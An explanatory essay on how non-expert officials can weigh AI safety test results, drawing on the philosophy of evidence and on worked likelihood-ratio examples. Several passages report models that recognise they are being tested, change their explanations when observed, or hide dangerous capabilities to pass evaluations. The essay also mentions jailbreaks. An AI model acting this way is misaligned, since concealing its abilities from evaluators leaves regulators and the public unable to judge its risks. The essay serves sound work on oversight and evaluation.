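# How Lay Decision-Makers Should Assess Safety Evidence They Cannot Interpret

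## What is a lay decision-maker being asked to judge?

Governments decide whether people may take a new drug, run a reactor or fly in a new type of aircraft, and some now decide whether a company may release an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. Specialists run the tests behind these decisions, but ministers, legislators, judges and senior officials make the decisions, and most of them could not tell a good test from a poor one. They have to rely on a safety claim, which is a statement that a system will not, or is unlikely to, cause a specified harm under stated conditions. A lay decision-maker is a person who has the authority to act on a safety claim but lacks the training to assess the evidence for it.

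In this invented case, a company wants to release a new AI model to the public, and a ministry official can allow the release or stop it. The official trained as a lawyer and has never worked in a laboratory or written software. The company has sent only one page, on which it states that its staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the model "did not reach the threshold". The page does not describe the tests.

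Something similar happened in Washington in June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence for distributing two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called this an apparently significant new use of export control powers. The department was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The department issued the order without an interagency review, and a senior Commerce official told a House committee that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Two weeks later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place to release Mythos 5 to a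 list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which is based on a copy of that letter, left it unclear how Anthropic had met the original concerns. By the end of the month the department had lifted the controls on both models, and neither it nor Anthropic had given details of any technical change.

Lutnick's staff may have examined the evidence closely, but the public record contains only his finding that the safeguards were adequate. The job of commerce secretary doesn't require training in computer security.

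### The terms on the page

An AI evaluation is usually a test in which people give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including dangerous tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a test in which people without expertise tried to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for participants with an AI model as for those with only the internet.

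A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI ran one on how its GPT models act when they operate a computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes, in which a model departs from what its developers and users intended, fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also uses "safety evaluation" for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an official who reads the phrase has to find out which kind of test the writer means.

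A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The company in the invented case might have written a year earlier that it would restrict a model's answers on biology once the model could give substantial help to someone with no laboratory training. CSIS uses "threshold", or "gate", to mean the point beyond which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Where that point lies is a matter of fact, whereas the company chose its own threshold, so a model can stay below the company's threshold and still make the harm feasible for some people.

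A system card is the report of test results and safety conclusions that a developer publishes with a model. In *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz promises to review the one for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the cards can give little detail about how the developer arrived at its results.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The official's company could have written one. In it, the company might argue that the model is safe to offer to the public because it cannot teach a novice the hand skills that virus work demands, and because a filter blocks most requests about dangerous viruses. Under each reason, the company would list the tests that support it. The official could then at least see which steps the conclusion depends on, but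 would find it as hard as before to tell whether the tests are any good.

### Four judgements in one sentence

To accept "did not reach the threshold" as grounds for a release, the official needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the company test?
2. What did it find?
3. Does the finding support the claim?
4. Is the remaining risk acceptable?

It can be hard to tell what the company tested. CSET discusses the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Evaluators might use a score on biology questions to measure whether the model gives technically sound protocols, or the time a person saves in planning to measure whether its help improves a bad actor's plan. These are all proxies, since nobody carries out an attack to see whether it works. CSIS points out that results also vary considerably with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user.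 The official would need to know some virology, and something about how people get the best out of a model, to judge whether the company chose a sensible proxy and tried hard enough.

The official is also being asked to judge the finding itself. The 4.7 in the protocol study is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If, hypothetically, 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would put the other group at about 34%. If half had succeeded, it would be about 82%. A reader who took the number to mean "nearly five times as likely" would be wrong in either case. The official also could not easily compare one company's figure with another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report of October 2026, notes that developers differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that the European rules leave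 them considerable discretion over all three.

The hardest technical question is whether a finding supports the claim. The protocol study concerned writing, while a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS discusses alongside it, found that AI had no significant effect on completing multi-stage bench work. The two results need not conflict, because they measured different things and "no significant effect" means that the researchers could not distinguish any effect from chance, which is weaker than showing that there was none. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the official's model is new. CSET describes a third study, on planning a biological attack, which found that differences in participants' own expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Deciding how much each result bears on the official's model takes statistics as well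 as biology. Safety evaluations raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reported that Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly, so the 3.4% may not hold when it is unobserved.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires technical answers as inputs, since nobody can weigh a risk of unknown size, but the weighing itself needs no technical competence. Suppose two virologists agree on every fact about the model, including the probability that it contributes to an outbreak. One would release it because it will also speed up vaccine research. The other would not, because the people who might die have had no say. More virology would not settle their disagreement, which is about whose interests count and how much, who bears the harm, and what risks a society will accept for a benefit. An official who answers to the public has at least as good a claim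 to decide those things as a virologist does.

The company's sentence combines these questions. Whoever set the threshold had already decided how much help with a weapon is tolerable. An official who accepts "did not reach the threshold" as a reason to allow the release also accepts that decision, perhaps without noticing. Setting the threshold well takes technical knowledge, but an official can ask who set it and what they were prepared to tolerate without having any.

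### Who counts as lay

Whether a person is lay, and to what degree, depends on the evidence they are judging. A physicist who reads a biology test is lay. A virologist who reads an AI biology test is partly lay, because the result depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. A machine learning engineer could judge that, but may know nothing about viruses.

Specialists can be lay even within their own fields. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophical paper on reliance on experts, describes a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require. Most theorists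 could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

A regulator may employ excellent specialists but be led by someone who is not one. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The directorship does not require a background in machine learning. The head of such a body can ask staff to read the tests, but then has to judge their memorandum, which is a smaller problem than the official's but of the same kind.

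### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig's paper is the classic defence of this sort of reliance. He takes an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition, and a layman, B, who does not. B has not done the inquiry that would produce the evidence and is not competent to do it. B cannot assess the merits of what A found and may not even understand it. But B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing the proposition. For instance, B may know that A has studied the question long and systematically. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make B's belief in the proposition rational.

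He adds that B's reasons are not evidence for the proposition itself. The case for it is no stronger after B learns of A's work than it was before, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. One could object that if a competent virologist's verdict rightly makes the official more confident, it must be evidence of some sort. Hardwig replies that this turns on how one defines the word, and that he needs only the point that B's reasons depend on A's. (The same word covers both indicator evidence, a fact that reliably goes with the truth of a claim, and normative evidence, a fact that gives a particular person reason to believe it.)

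Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to call beliefs held on expert authority irrational. In any complex culture, more is known that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If relying on expert authority made beliefs irrational, most beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

Hardwig argues that if the expert is better placed to judge, it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. On his view, the layman may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are good, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound. He is arguing against an ideal he traces to Kant's maxim "think for oneself". Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* quotes a fuller version of the ideal from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, on which autonomous people decide on reasons they themselves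 possess, whose significance they appreciate, and whose bearing on the decision they could explain if asked. The official with one page meets none of these conditions.

Some philosophers agree with Hardwig in stronger terms. Dellsén reports that Michael Huemer thinks critical thinking is irresponsible where it is less reliable than asking experts, and that Linda Zagzebski finds it incoherent to prefer one's own conclusion to that of an equally trustworthy peer. Dellsén objects that such views do not explain why human beings developed, biologically and culturally, to think things through at all. Vaidya (2013) finds a reason in the purpose of public debate, which is to reach rational assent through free deliberation. Nobody can give such assent without at least a minimum of critical thinking.

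Matheson's own defence applies most directly to the official. He grants that deferring is the more reliable way to reach a true answer, but says a novice who works through the reasons still gains understanding and becomes better able to respond to new information. He gives the example of a man who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine, then hears that some studies were seriously flawed. The man cannot tell whether this matters because he never knew which studies his source relied on. The official would be in the same position if a newspaper reported, a month after the release, that a well-known biology benchmark had leaked into the training data of several models. An official who knew which tests the company's sentence was based on could ask whether that benchmark was one of them.

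Hardwig seems to be right about the tests themselves. Spending a few evenings with a virology textbook would not make the official a better judge of the experiment than the people who ran it, and might well make the official more confident in bad judgments. Matheson's point still holds, because a person can defer to a verdict and also learn in outline what it is based on.

Hardwig does allow the layman to refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from the field. He thinks such suspicions matter more for laymen than for peers, who can test an argument on its merits and detect a colleague's bias. In the invented case, the company that wrote the official's page stands to earn money from the release. The official therefore has much less reason to rely on the company's word alone, even though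 its sentence may be true, and this is one reason to bring in outside evaluators. When experts disagree and ranking them doesn't help, Hardwig advises the layman to suspend belief if possible. Even if the official does so, leaving the page unanswered is in effect a decision, because it keeps the model off the market.

Hardwig's argument covers only propositions for which there is evidence, and only those within the expert's field. He says he believes, without having the evidence, that nuclear power plants are not safe "(enough)". Engineers could tell him how often a reactor is likely to fail, but they could not decide for him what failure rate is too high. The company's biologists are no better placed to make that kind of judgment for the official.

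## Does a test result count as evidence for a reader who cannot interpret it?

Measles often causes Koplik spots, small white marks inside the mouth that appear shortly before the rash. The spots were a reliable sign of the disease even before doctors discovered that they were. Thomas Kelly uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Evidence* (2006) to distinguish indicator evidence from normative evidence.

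Koplik spots were indicator evidence of measles before anyone knew of the connection. Whether they are also normative evidence depends on what the observer knows. A doctor who finds the spots has reason to believe that the child has measles, but a father who has never heard of them can see the same spots and have no such reason.

Suppose the father is not to blame for his ignorance, because he has never had a chance to learn about the link. Then it is reasonable for him to be no more confident of measles than he was before he looked. Kelly goes further and says that it would be unreasonable for him to become more confident. As far as the father knows, the spots have no more to do with measles than with mumps or something the child ate. If seeing them entitled him to think measles more likely, it would equally entitle him to think mumps more likely, or to think the child healthy. If he settled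 on measles, he would be right, but only by luck.

Reliabilists could disagree, because they hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Suppose the father has always had an unexplained urge to think "measles" when he sees such spots, and he is right as often as the doctor. On the simplest form of reliabilism, his belief is justified too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* describes a worker who can tell male chicks from female ones without knowing how, and who has never been told whether he gets them right. It is hard to accept that he is justified in believing that a given chick is female, and harder still if someone tells him he is usually wrong. Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, therefore adds that the believer must have no evidence against the reliability of the process. An official who trusted every company's safety page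 might also be right nearly every time if the companies happened to be careful, but would go on trusting the pages if the companies stopped being careful.

### Evidence relative to a background

Since the spots give the doctor a reason and the father none, some philosophers treat normative evidence as a relation between three things: E is evidence for H relative to a background theory T. Here E is the fact that the child has the spots, H is the hypothesis that the child has measles, and T is what the person already accepts about the world. The doctor's T includes the link between the spots and the disease, and the father's does not. In terms of probability, E is evidence for H relative to T if

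P(H | E and T) > P(H | T),

that is, if H is more probable given the fact and the background together than it is given the background alone. The size of the increase also depends on T.

It is less clear what T may include. It might be everything the person believes, only what they justifiably believe, or only what they know. *What is Relative Confirmation?* (Christensen, 1997) examines several answers and finds problems with each.

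Requiring T to be true is too strict. Christensen imagines two scientists in different worlds who have the same evidence and the same well-supported belief in T, which is true in only one of the worlds. Both become more confident in H when they learn E. If T had to be true, only one of them would have responded to a reason, although they reasoned in the same way. The argument also seems to count against requiring knowledge of T, since nobody can know something false.

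One reason to require only belief in T is that a person who accepts T, learns E and becomes no more confident in H is making a mistake by their own standards. But under that requirement, almost anything could be evidence for someone with the right prejudice. An official convinced, without grounds, that technology companies never exaggerate would have a reason to believe the company's page. Christensen allows that such a person may have some reason to believe H, though their belief in H remains open to criticism because it rests on an irrational belief.

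One could instead require good reason to believe T. That deals with the prejudiced official, but it raises the question of what supports T. If T has support only relative to a further background, and that background only relative to another, the explanation never ends.

Even a well-supported T may be unsuitable, depending on where its support comes from. Suppose the company's covering letter assures the official that its tests are rigorous. If T includes that assurance, the test result seems to support the safety claim. But the official's only reason to think the tests rigorous is the word of the company making the claim. Some philosophers therefore require T to have support that is independent of both E and H. Christensen objects that nobody can apply this rule without already knowing which beliefs support which, and that this is much of what a theory of confirmation was meant to explain.

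His objection is serious for anyone building such a theory, and he leaves the question open. It matters much less to the official, who only has to ask, "Would I think these tests were good if the company hadn't told me so?" Officials also have good reason to hold themselves to the stricter standard, because they have to defend their decisions to people who do not share their assumptions.

### The page, line by line

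The official's page contains very little, and the same few words support some claims much better than others.

| On the page | Claim it might support | What the official would already have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon | The company ran a test of some kind | Companies rarely tell ministries outright lies |
| The model "did not reach the threshold" | The company counts the result as a pass | Companies rarely tell ministries outright lies |
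| The model "did not reach the threshold" | The model would give little help to someone making a weapon | The test measures that kind of help, the testers tried hard to draw it out, and the threshold lies below the level at which help becomes dangerous |
| No description of the tests | The tests were weak | Companies with strong tests usually describe them |

The official trained as a lawyer and knows what a company risks by lying to a ministry, so the page gives them reason to believe that a test took place and that the company was satisfied with the result. But the release depends on whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and the official has no beliefs about that subject that would connect the result to the claim.

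The company's result may come from a team of virologists who spent four months trying and failing to get dangerous help out of the model, or from two interns who spent an afternoon on it. The result would be strong indicator evidence in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, but the official would see the same page in both cases and have the same reason to believe it.

The missing description is harder to interpret. An official could count it against the company if they knew that companies with strong tests usually describe them. But few officials could know this, because developers, as GovAI noted, differ so much in what they report.

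The father has at least seen the spots, whereas the official has seen only a sentence about the results. If the company sent all two hundred pages of virology data, the official would be in roughly the father's position, able to see the evidence but without the background to interpret it. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, argued similarly that historians can in principle use anything perceptible as evidence, but in practice can use it only if they bring the right historical knowledge to it.

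### Achinstein's four kinds

Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, divides the subject more finely. He recognises four kinds of evidence, and two of them do not depend on the reader at all. Potential evidence is a true fact from which one can correctly reason to a hypothesis, even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Veridical evidence requires the hypothesis to be true as well. Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, lists the conditions for it:

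1. Given the fact e and the background information b, the probability of an explanatory connection between e and the hypothesis h is greater than 1/2.
2. e, b and h are all true.
3. e does not logically entail h.
4. There really is an explanatory connection: h explains e, e explains h, or something else explains both.

In Achinstein's example, Sam has spots on his belly, and his doctor takes them as a sign of measles. A later test shows that Sam has a rare virus that occasionally causes the same spots. The spots are potential evidence of measles because they usually indicate it, but they are not veridical evidence because Sam does not have measles.

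The explanatory connection can also be missing when the claim is true. Suppose the official's model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and it gave no useful answers in the test, but only because a faulty filter rejected every question before it reached the model. The result would not be veridical evidence for the claim, because the model's lack of ability does not explain the result.

Philosophers disagree about whether a famous null result, in which the effect being tested for did not appear, was evidence. The physicist Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between electrified plates, saw no deflection, and concluded that the rays carried no charge. J. J. Thomson later removed more of the gas from the tube and found that the plates did deflect the rays. Achinstein holds that Hertz's result was never real evidence, however justified Hertz was in treating it as such, as Leplin reports in *Philosophy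 of Science Matters*. Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper (2016), in *Veridical and Misleading Evidence*, allow evidence to be both genuine and misleading, as when a good diagnostic test comes back positive for a healthy patient. Rowbottom (2013), in *Empirical evidence claims are a priori*, argues that changes in background information can explain cases where evidence proves flawed. On that approach, one could say that Hertz's result supported his conclusion only on the assumption that the tube was empty enough. On all three accounts, Hertz could be reasonable and still be wrong because of his experimental setup. Testers who give an AI model too little time or poor tools may get the same kind of null result.

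Achinstein's other two kinds of evidence depend on the reader. Evidence relative to an epistemic situation is what a person can reasonably treat as evidence, given their beliefs and ability to draw inferences. This is close to Kelly's normative evidence. Subjective evidence is whatever a person takes to be evidence.

A test report can contain potential or veridical evidence regardless of who reads it, but a lay reader cannot tell whether it does. It can easily supply subjective evidence, since a confident tone and a few decimal places may be enough to persuade someone. To decide responsibly, the official needs evidence relative to their own situation. A list of results provides that for a virologist, but for the official, the report would have to add background that they can understand and have some independent reason to accept.

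Achinstein thinks only veridical evidence really matters to scientists, because they want a sign of the truth and not just something it is reasonable to believe. Philip Kitcher objects that this is like telling scientists to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it. Achinstein replies that he is defining evidence, and that working out when someone has it is a separate task. Newman thinks it is too early to say that scientists want one concept rather than the other. Both concepts are useful in the official's case, because the public wants the model to be safe in fact, but the official can act only on what there is reason to believe before the release.

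### What it takes to have evidence

The official must have the evidence before the background can help. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of all and only the propositions the person knows. He argues that evidence must be something that a hypothesis can explain, that can have a probability, and that can rule out a hypothesis. Only propositions, which are true or false, meet all three conditions. For example, the proposition that a knife is bloody can have a probability, but the knife itself cannot.

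Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, propose that an attitude towards a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. In later work they identify that evidence with the person's current mental states. On this view, two people in exactly the same mental state would be justified in the same beliefs.

These theories disagree about a case that should worry regulators. Officials in two countries receive identical pages reporting that a model stayed below the threshold. One company ran the test described, and the other made up the result, which is false. The two officials have the same background and think the same thoughts as they read. On Conee and Feldman's view, they have the same evidence and are equally justified. On Williamson's view, the official who received the real result may come to know that the model stayed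 below the threshold, and that fact then becomes part of her evidence. The other official cannot know this about his model, because it is false. His evidence includes only the fact that the company reported it, though he cannot tell that he has less evidence than she does. Williamson accepts this consequence because he thinks people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is.

He has to explain why the deceived official is any better off than someone who believes the claim on a whim. The usual answer is that the victim of an illusion still knows how things appear. Kelly notes that some philosophers find this unconvincing for perception, where people rarely form beliefs about appearances. It works better for documents, because a reader normally notices that a claim appears on the page and can keep that separate from whether the claim is true. An official who does this will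 at least have an accurate idea of their evidence.

Neither theory counts measurements in the company's files as the official's evidence. Both can explain why a virologist might get more from the same page. She knows more, or has more in her mind, before she reads it. Conee and Feldman add that a belief should both fit the evidence and be properly based on it. An official who has good grounds for believing the model is safe, but believes it because the minister wants it released, would fail that test.

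### Evidence a person fails to take up

If only what people already know counts as evidence, those who ignore information can be judged justified when they are not. In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, Simion (2024) gives the example of a detective who hears that John is a butler and a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that a witness saw the only butler of that description stab the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the last part. Knowledge requires belief, so on Williamson's view the stabbing is not part of his evidence, and he is justified in thinking John innocent. Simion finds that conclusion plainly wrong.

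On her account, a fact e is evidence for a person that p if and only if the person is in a position to know e, and e makes p more probable on that person's total evidence. A person is in a position to know a fact, roughly, when it is within easy reach of their mind. This depends partly on their mental capacities. A car in the driveway is evidence for Simion that its owner is home, but not for her three-year-old son, who cannot make the inference. People can also take in only so much at once. Surroundings matter too, so a person ought to read the newspaper on the table but need not read a letter hidden under the doormat.

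Suppose the newspaper on the official's desk reports that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. On Simion's account, this would be evidence for the official, who would be at fault for ignoring it. It weakens the link between a test result and the claim the result supports, and the official can see that without knowing any virology. Philosophers call such a fact an undercutting defeater.

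The official who cannot tell whether a virology test is any good seems to gain no evidence from two hundred pages of results. For Simion, a fact is evidence for a person only if it is within their reach and raises the probability of the claim on the evidence they already have. Reach depends on the kind of thinker a person is, chiefly on how the mind is built, so biases and previous beliefs are no excuse. An untrained adult has the same sort of mind as a virologist, so on the first condition alone the official might be at fault for learning nothing from the results. But the results seem to fail the second condition. Simion says that a reliable clairvoyant gains no evidence from his visions while he doesn't know they are reliable, and the official seems to be in the same position.

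### Whether a regulator's ignorance is blameless

Kelly's case assumes that the ignorant person never had a chance to learn. Sandy Goldberg's *Should have known* instead considers people who fail to know something that others are entitled to expect them to know. Goldberg argues that these people should have known it. The entitlement may come from a legitimate social practice or from more general moral and epistemic standards. For example, a patient is entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with medical research. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) covers expectations that people have certain competences, have completed certain inquiries or have consulted experts, including professional and institutional expectations. Several of these plausibly apply to someone with the power to stop a release.

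Simion objects in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, another chapter of her book, that Goldberg's view lets bad social norms decide what people ought to believe. If everyone in a ministry approved safety pages without reading them, and the public expected nothing better, an official who did the same would meet everyone's expectations. Goldberg can reply that such a practice is not legitimate, or that general standards of inquiry still apply. He would then have to explain what makes an expectation legitimate, but it is hard to believe that the official has done nothing wrong.

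Nobody could fairly have expected the official in the invented case to learn virology before the decision was due. But the official could have emailed the company to ask which tests it ran, who ran them, how long they took and who set the threshold, and could have asked a government scientist to look at the answers. An official who does neither is not in the father's position. If the company refuses to answer, the official still does not know what the tests were, but is no longer to blame for that and has learned that the company refused.

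If a legislature gives a ministry power over AI releases but no money to hire scientists, it makes the official's ignorance likely. The blame may then belong to the people who wrote the budget rather than to the official.

An official who should have learned to read the result has no more reason to believe the safety claim than one who never could have. Philosophers disagree about whether fault can take a reason away. Suppose the company's earlier tests were good, so the official has some reason to trust this page, but one email would have revealed that this test took only an afternoon. Critics of evidentialism hold that the official's belief is not justified, because the official should have had that information. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes Conee and Feldman's reply that their thesis concerns only the evidence people have, however they came to have it, and that irresponsible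 actions can lead to justified beliefs. On their view, the official's belief could be justified even if it was formed carelessly. Either way, the official should have sent the email before deciding.

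## How does the reader's background change what a result supports?

Suppose the official sends the email and the company answers every question in it. How much the answers help depends on the official's background competence, which is the knowledge and skill needed to see what a result does and does not support. The official needs facts about the test, such as how often it misses a dangerous model, and the skill to work out what those facts imply. The official also needs to know other possible explanations for the result, because someone who has never thought of a faulty filter will not ask about one.

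### What a pass is worth

The company reported a null result. How strongly that supports the safety claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that a model is safe,

likelihood ratio = P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous).

If the ratio is 1, a pass supports neither side. The denominator depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a danger that is present. A test with 90% sensitivity lets 10% of dangerous models through.

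The numbers in this example are invented. Before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model like the official's is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. The test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time if virologists spent four months on it, but only 20% of the time if two interns spent an afternoon on it. A specialist who has seen the company's files knows which of these happened. The official is still waiting for a reply and thinks the two are equally likely.

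The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 such models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe.

| | Specialist who knows sensitivity is 90% | Specialist who knows sensitivity is 20% | Official who thinks the two equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 10% | 80% | (10% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 45% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
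| Safe models that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| All models that pass | 780 | 920 | 850 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% | 160 ÷ 920 = 17.4% | 90 ÷ 850 = 10.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5 | 95 ÷ 80 = 1.19 | 95 ÷ 45 = 2.11 |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers with less arithmetic. Before the test, the odds are 4 to 1 that the model is safe. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9.5 makes them 38 to 1, which is a 1 in 39 chance of danger, or 2.6%.

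The official's 10.6% is slightly above 10.0%, the midpoint of the specialists' figures, because a pass makes it a little more likely that the interns ran the test. The interns' test passes 92% of all models and the virologists' test only 78%. All three readers have reasoned correctly from the same pass and differ only in what they know about the test.

The official would have learned more from a failed test. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) imagines an expedition looking for the fossil of a form intermediate between two species. Everyone agrees that finding one would settle the question, because a form that never existed can't leave a fossil. Everyone also agrees that finding nothing is some evidence against the form's existence. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely such an animal was to leave a fossil where the expedition dug, and scientists can reasonably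 disagree about that.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are similar, since a model could hardly write a working laboratory protocol if it lacked the ability. In the invented example, a fail is not conclusive, because 40 of the 800 safe models also fail. But even the interns' test catches 40 dangerous models, so a fail on it would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 50%, while a pass would lower it only to 17.4%.

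### Having the facts and using them

The company's reply might give both figures, 90% and 95%. An official could then reason that since 10% of dangerous models pass, there is a 10% chance that this one is dangerous. That confuses the chance that a dangerous model passes with the chance that a model that passed is dangerous. With these numbers, the second chance is 2.6%, so the official would be too worried. If 60% of such models had been dangerous to begin with, it would be 13.6%, and the official would not be worried enough.

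This official has good reasons but has used them badly. Philosophers distinguish having justification to believe something from having a justified belief in it (Silva, *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*). On a common view, a belief is justified if the person has good reasons for it and bases it on them.

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, argues that a belief can be unjustified even when someone has good reasons for it and bases it on them. In one of his examples, two jurors know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim and was at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the murder weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty, but one of them relied on a tea-leaf reading to decide that the facts point to guilt. Turri considers her belief unjustified and compares her to a carpenter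 who has the finest tools and lumber but puts the pieces together wrongly.

Turri also thinks that a person has justification for believing something because they have the ability to reach that belief competently. This would matter if the company later said that it had disclosed everything. On the common view, the official had good reasons, from the figures, but used them badly. On Turri's view, an official with no competent way of getting from the figures to a conclusion never had justification for it, though one who knew how to do the sum but was careless did have it.

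Silva disputes that a justified belief must be based on the reasons that justify it. Even if he is right, officials have a practical reason to care how they reach their conclusions. Someone who reached 2.6% by a lucky guess would not know to change it to 17.4% on hearing that interns ran the test.

The company could not supply the missing skill by adding the formula to its email, because the official would still have to know which number goes where. A note explaining that would help only if the official could apply the note. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, makes this point with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts A and accepts that A implies B, but still does not accept B. Achilles keeps adding the premise that B follows from what the Tortoise has already accepted, but this doesn't help because the Tortoise still has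 to draw the inference.

Kearl's argument is about basic abilities, such as generalising from a sample, which people use to acquire all their other abilities. He grants that much everyday expertise may consist of background beliefs. The official already has the basic abilities, so a worked example and an hour's practice would probably be enough to learn how to do the sum.

Reading the test itself takes a skill that is harder to pass on. According to *Knowledge from Perceived Indicators and Background Knowledge*, a person has to recognise both what sort of sign they are looking at and what it indicates. A virologist reading the model's answers might notice that a protocol marked as a failure lacks only a step that any laboratory worker would supply. The official could read the same protocol and see the same mark without noticing this.

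### Explanations the reader has not considered

Kearl also describes two birdwatchers, an expert named Ed and a novice named Neil, who hear a song that sounds like a bird of prey. Neil concludes that it is a bird of prey, while Ed concludes only that it is either a bird of prey or a bird that mimics one. Kearl thinks both are rational, since Neil has never heard of mimics. Ed's expertise makes him more cautious. Similarly, an official who feels sure after reading "did not reach the threshold" may, like Neil, not know what else could explain the result, while a specialist may hesitate over the same words because they know more ways a test can go wrong.

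If Ed tells Neil about mimics, Neil should become less confident, even though he has not heard another note. Kelly gives a historical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many organisms have features that help them flourish in their usual surroundings. One explanation is that an intelligent creator designed them, and in the nineteenth century Darwin's theory offered another. Kelly finds it plausible that having a second explanation weakened the support those features gave to design, even for someone who had no reason to prefer Darwin's theory.

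The likelihood ratio helps show how this can happen. Its denominator is the probability of the result if the claim is false, which has to cover every way the claim could be false and the result still occur. When a reader learns of another such way, the denominator usually goes up, which lowers the ratio.

The specialist who put the danger at 2.6% might read in a newspaper that some models recognise tests and hide what they can do. Suppose the specialist now thinks that a dangerous model would do this half the time and would then always pass. The rest of the time, it would pass 10% of the time, as before. A dangerous model's chance of passing is then

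(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 55%.

Of the 200 dangerous models, 110 would pass, along with the same 760 safe ones, so 12.6% of the models that pass (110 of 870) would be dangerous. The specialist's estimate of the danger is now nearly five times as high, although nobody has run another test on the model.

One could object that the specialist did get new evidence, and here that is true, because the newspaper reported that some models really behave this way. Kelly's example avoids this complication, since the new theory is supposed to matter even before there is any reason to favour it. He notes that anyone who thinks justification changes only when evidence does would have to count the hypotheses a person knows of as part of their evidence.

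A careful specialist might also have allowed for unknown explanations from the start, and so never have been as confident as the 2.6% figure implies. That would be wise, though nobody can say exactly how much to allow for them. The official also doesn't know the explanations that specialists thought of years ago, but can fix this more easily by asking a government scientist, "How could a dangerous model have passed this test?"

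### Why sensitivity is hard to know for AI tests

A hospital can measure a measles test's sensitivity by trying it on children known to have measles. AI testers have no comparable supply of models known to be capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, so they have to judge sensitivity largely from how they designed and ran the test. Researchers often leave out even simpler information. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

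Testers may miss a danger if they don't do enough to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. In another project, the same model had better scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

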